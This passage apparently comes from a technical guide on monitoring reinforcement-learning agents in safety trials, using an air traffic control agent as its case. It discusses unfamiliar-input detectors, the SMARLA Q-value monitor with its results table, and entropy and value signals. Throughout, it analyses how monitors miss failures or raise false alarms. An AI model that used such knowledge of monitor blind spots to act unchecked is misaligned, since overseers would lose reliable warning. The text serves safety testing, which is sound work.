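Some changes won't match any condition on the list. A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares the agent's current input with data from earlier runs and raises an alarm if it finds nothing similar. One simple version measures the distance from the current input to its nearest neighbours in the earlier data. Another measures how strongly the network prefers its top answer. The case study suggests a detector of the second kind but notes that it comes from supervised classification, so developers would have to adapt it to a policy's action probabilities.

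Most detectors compare new inputs with the training data, but the agent doesn't always handle familiar situations well. In the firefighting study, a detector based on training data would have approved the Pyrenees coordinator in the Pyrenees, where it let most fires escape, and rejected it in Palisades, where it did well. For a trial, comparing inputs with test runs from regions where the record lists the agent as competent makes more sense.

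Frequent checks also produce frequent false alarms. A detector that runs with every six-second radar update makes 4,800 checks in eight hours. If 0.1% of those checks raise a false alarm, the controller gets about five in that time and may start to ignore alarms.

### How well can a monitor predict failure?

Other monitors use the agent's own estimates. The best evidence on how well these work comes from Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*. Their monitor watches Q-values, which estimate how much future reward will follow each available action. It works in four steps:

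1. Divide each Q-value by a chosen width d and round up. Two situations count as the same if this gives the same numbers for every action. In Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task, this reduced 424,962 situations to 1,659.
2. Mark which of these grouped situations have occurred so far in the run.
3. Give the marks to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that learned from earlier runs, each labelled as safe or unsafe. The forest estimates the probability that the current run will end in a safety violation.
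4. Raise an alarm when the top of a 95% confidence interval around that estimate reaches 50%.

The researchers tested SMARLA on 1,000 new runs of each of three tasks. In the highway task, an agent drives a car at speed on a three-lane road and fails if it hits another vehicle.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real | Average steps left after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
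| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 90% | 104.5 |
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 99% | 74.2 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 47% | 3.1 |

SMARLA did very well on the two simple tasks, with false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.2%. The highway task is closest to air traffic control, because other vehicles move around the agent and it can see only part of the road. On that task, SMARLA missed almost a third of the collisions and raised a false alarm in 4.8% of safe runs, and some of its warnings came only one step before the crash.

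The highway agent also failed in about 6% of runs, far more often than an agent entering a trial should. If a monitor with the same error rates were used on an agent that fails in 1% of runs, then over 10,000 runs it would catch about 68 of the 100 failures and raise about 475 false alarms. Only one alarm in eight would be real.

Testers can reduce false alarms by accepting later warnings. When Zolfagharian and colleagues raised an alarm only once the bottom of the confidence interval passed 50%, false alarms in Cart-Pole fell from 11 to zero, but the average alarm came at step 57 instead of step 41. The interval narrows as the forest gets more trees, even without new data, so it measures how stable the forest's average is, not how likely the prediction is to be correct.

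The monitor must also be trained on failures. Its training data contained between 215 and 279 unsafe runs per task. Testers would need about 20,000 runs to collect 200 failures from an agent that succeeds 99% of the time. At nine seconds per run, that would take about 50 hours on Bluebird's twin.

None of this shows that SMARLA would detect an agent leaving its envelope, because the test runs came from the same environments as the monitor's training data. The researchers had the monitor ignore any grouped situation that was new to it and continue, which worked in their experiments. They also describe stopping the run instead. Stopping is the better choice for a trial, where an unfamiliar situation may be the first sign that the agent has left its envelope.

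SMARLA can't monitor the case study's air traffic agent without changes either. It was built for Q-learning agents that always take the action with the highest value. The air traffic agent was trained with PPO, which gives a probability for each action but only a single value for the whole situation. That single value contains less information than a separate value for each action, so developers would have to test an adapted monitor from the beginning.

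### Why a confident policy can still be outside its envelope

For a policy that gives probabilities, the usual measure of confidence is entropy:

H = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. With five actions, H is 1.61 if all are equally likely. It falls to 0.18 if one action has a probability of 97% and the other four share the rest. A monitor could raise an alarm when entropy is high, because the policy has no clear preference.

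But entropy measures how strongly the policy prefers one action, and the preferred action can be wrong. Entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong. If a left turn and a right turn would both separate two aircraft safely, the policy may give each a probability of 50%.

A policy also can't become less confident about something it can't observe. Bluebird's published avoidance policy receives no information about wind. If two aircraft are in the same positions relative to each other and their routes, its inputs and action probabilities are the same in still air and in a 100-knot wind. The wind can affect its confidence only after the aircraft have drifted, and by then the range check on wind would already have switched the recommendations off.

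The value function has the same limitation, because it learned from the same inputs in the same simulator and is affected by any errors in either. The Go program KataGo likewise kept predicting a win until it was too late to avoid losing.

Testers can still check whether these signals are useful for a particular agent. They record entropy and value throughout the probe runs, including runs in the deficient regions, and measure how often the agent fails after each signal reaches a given level. If the value usually drops a minute before a failure with overtaking traffic, it is worth showing to the safety officer. If it stays high through most failures, showing it would falsely reassure the people who should be checking the agent.

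Even a useful signal, such as entropy, should only be able to switch the agent's recommendations off. If the test record covers at most two aircraft and a third arrives, low entropy is no reason to let the agent continue, because nobody has shown that low entropy means success with three.
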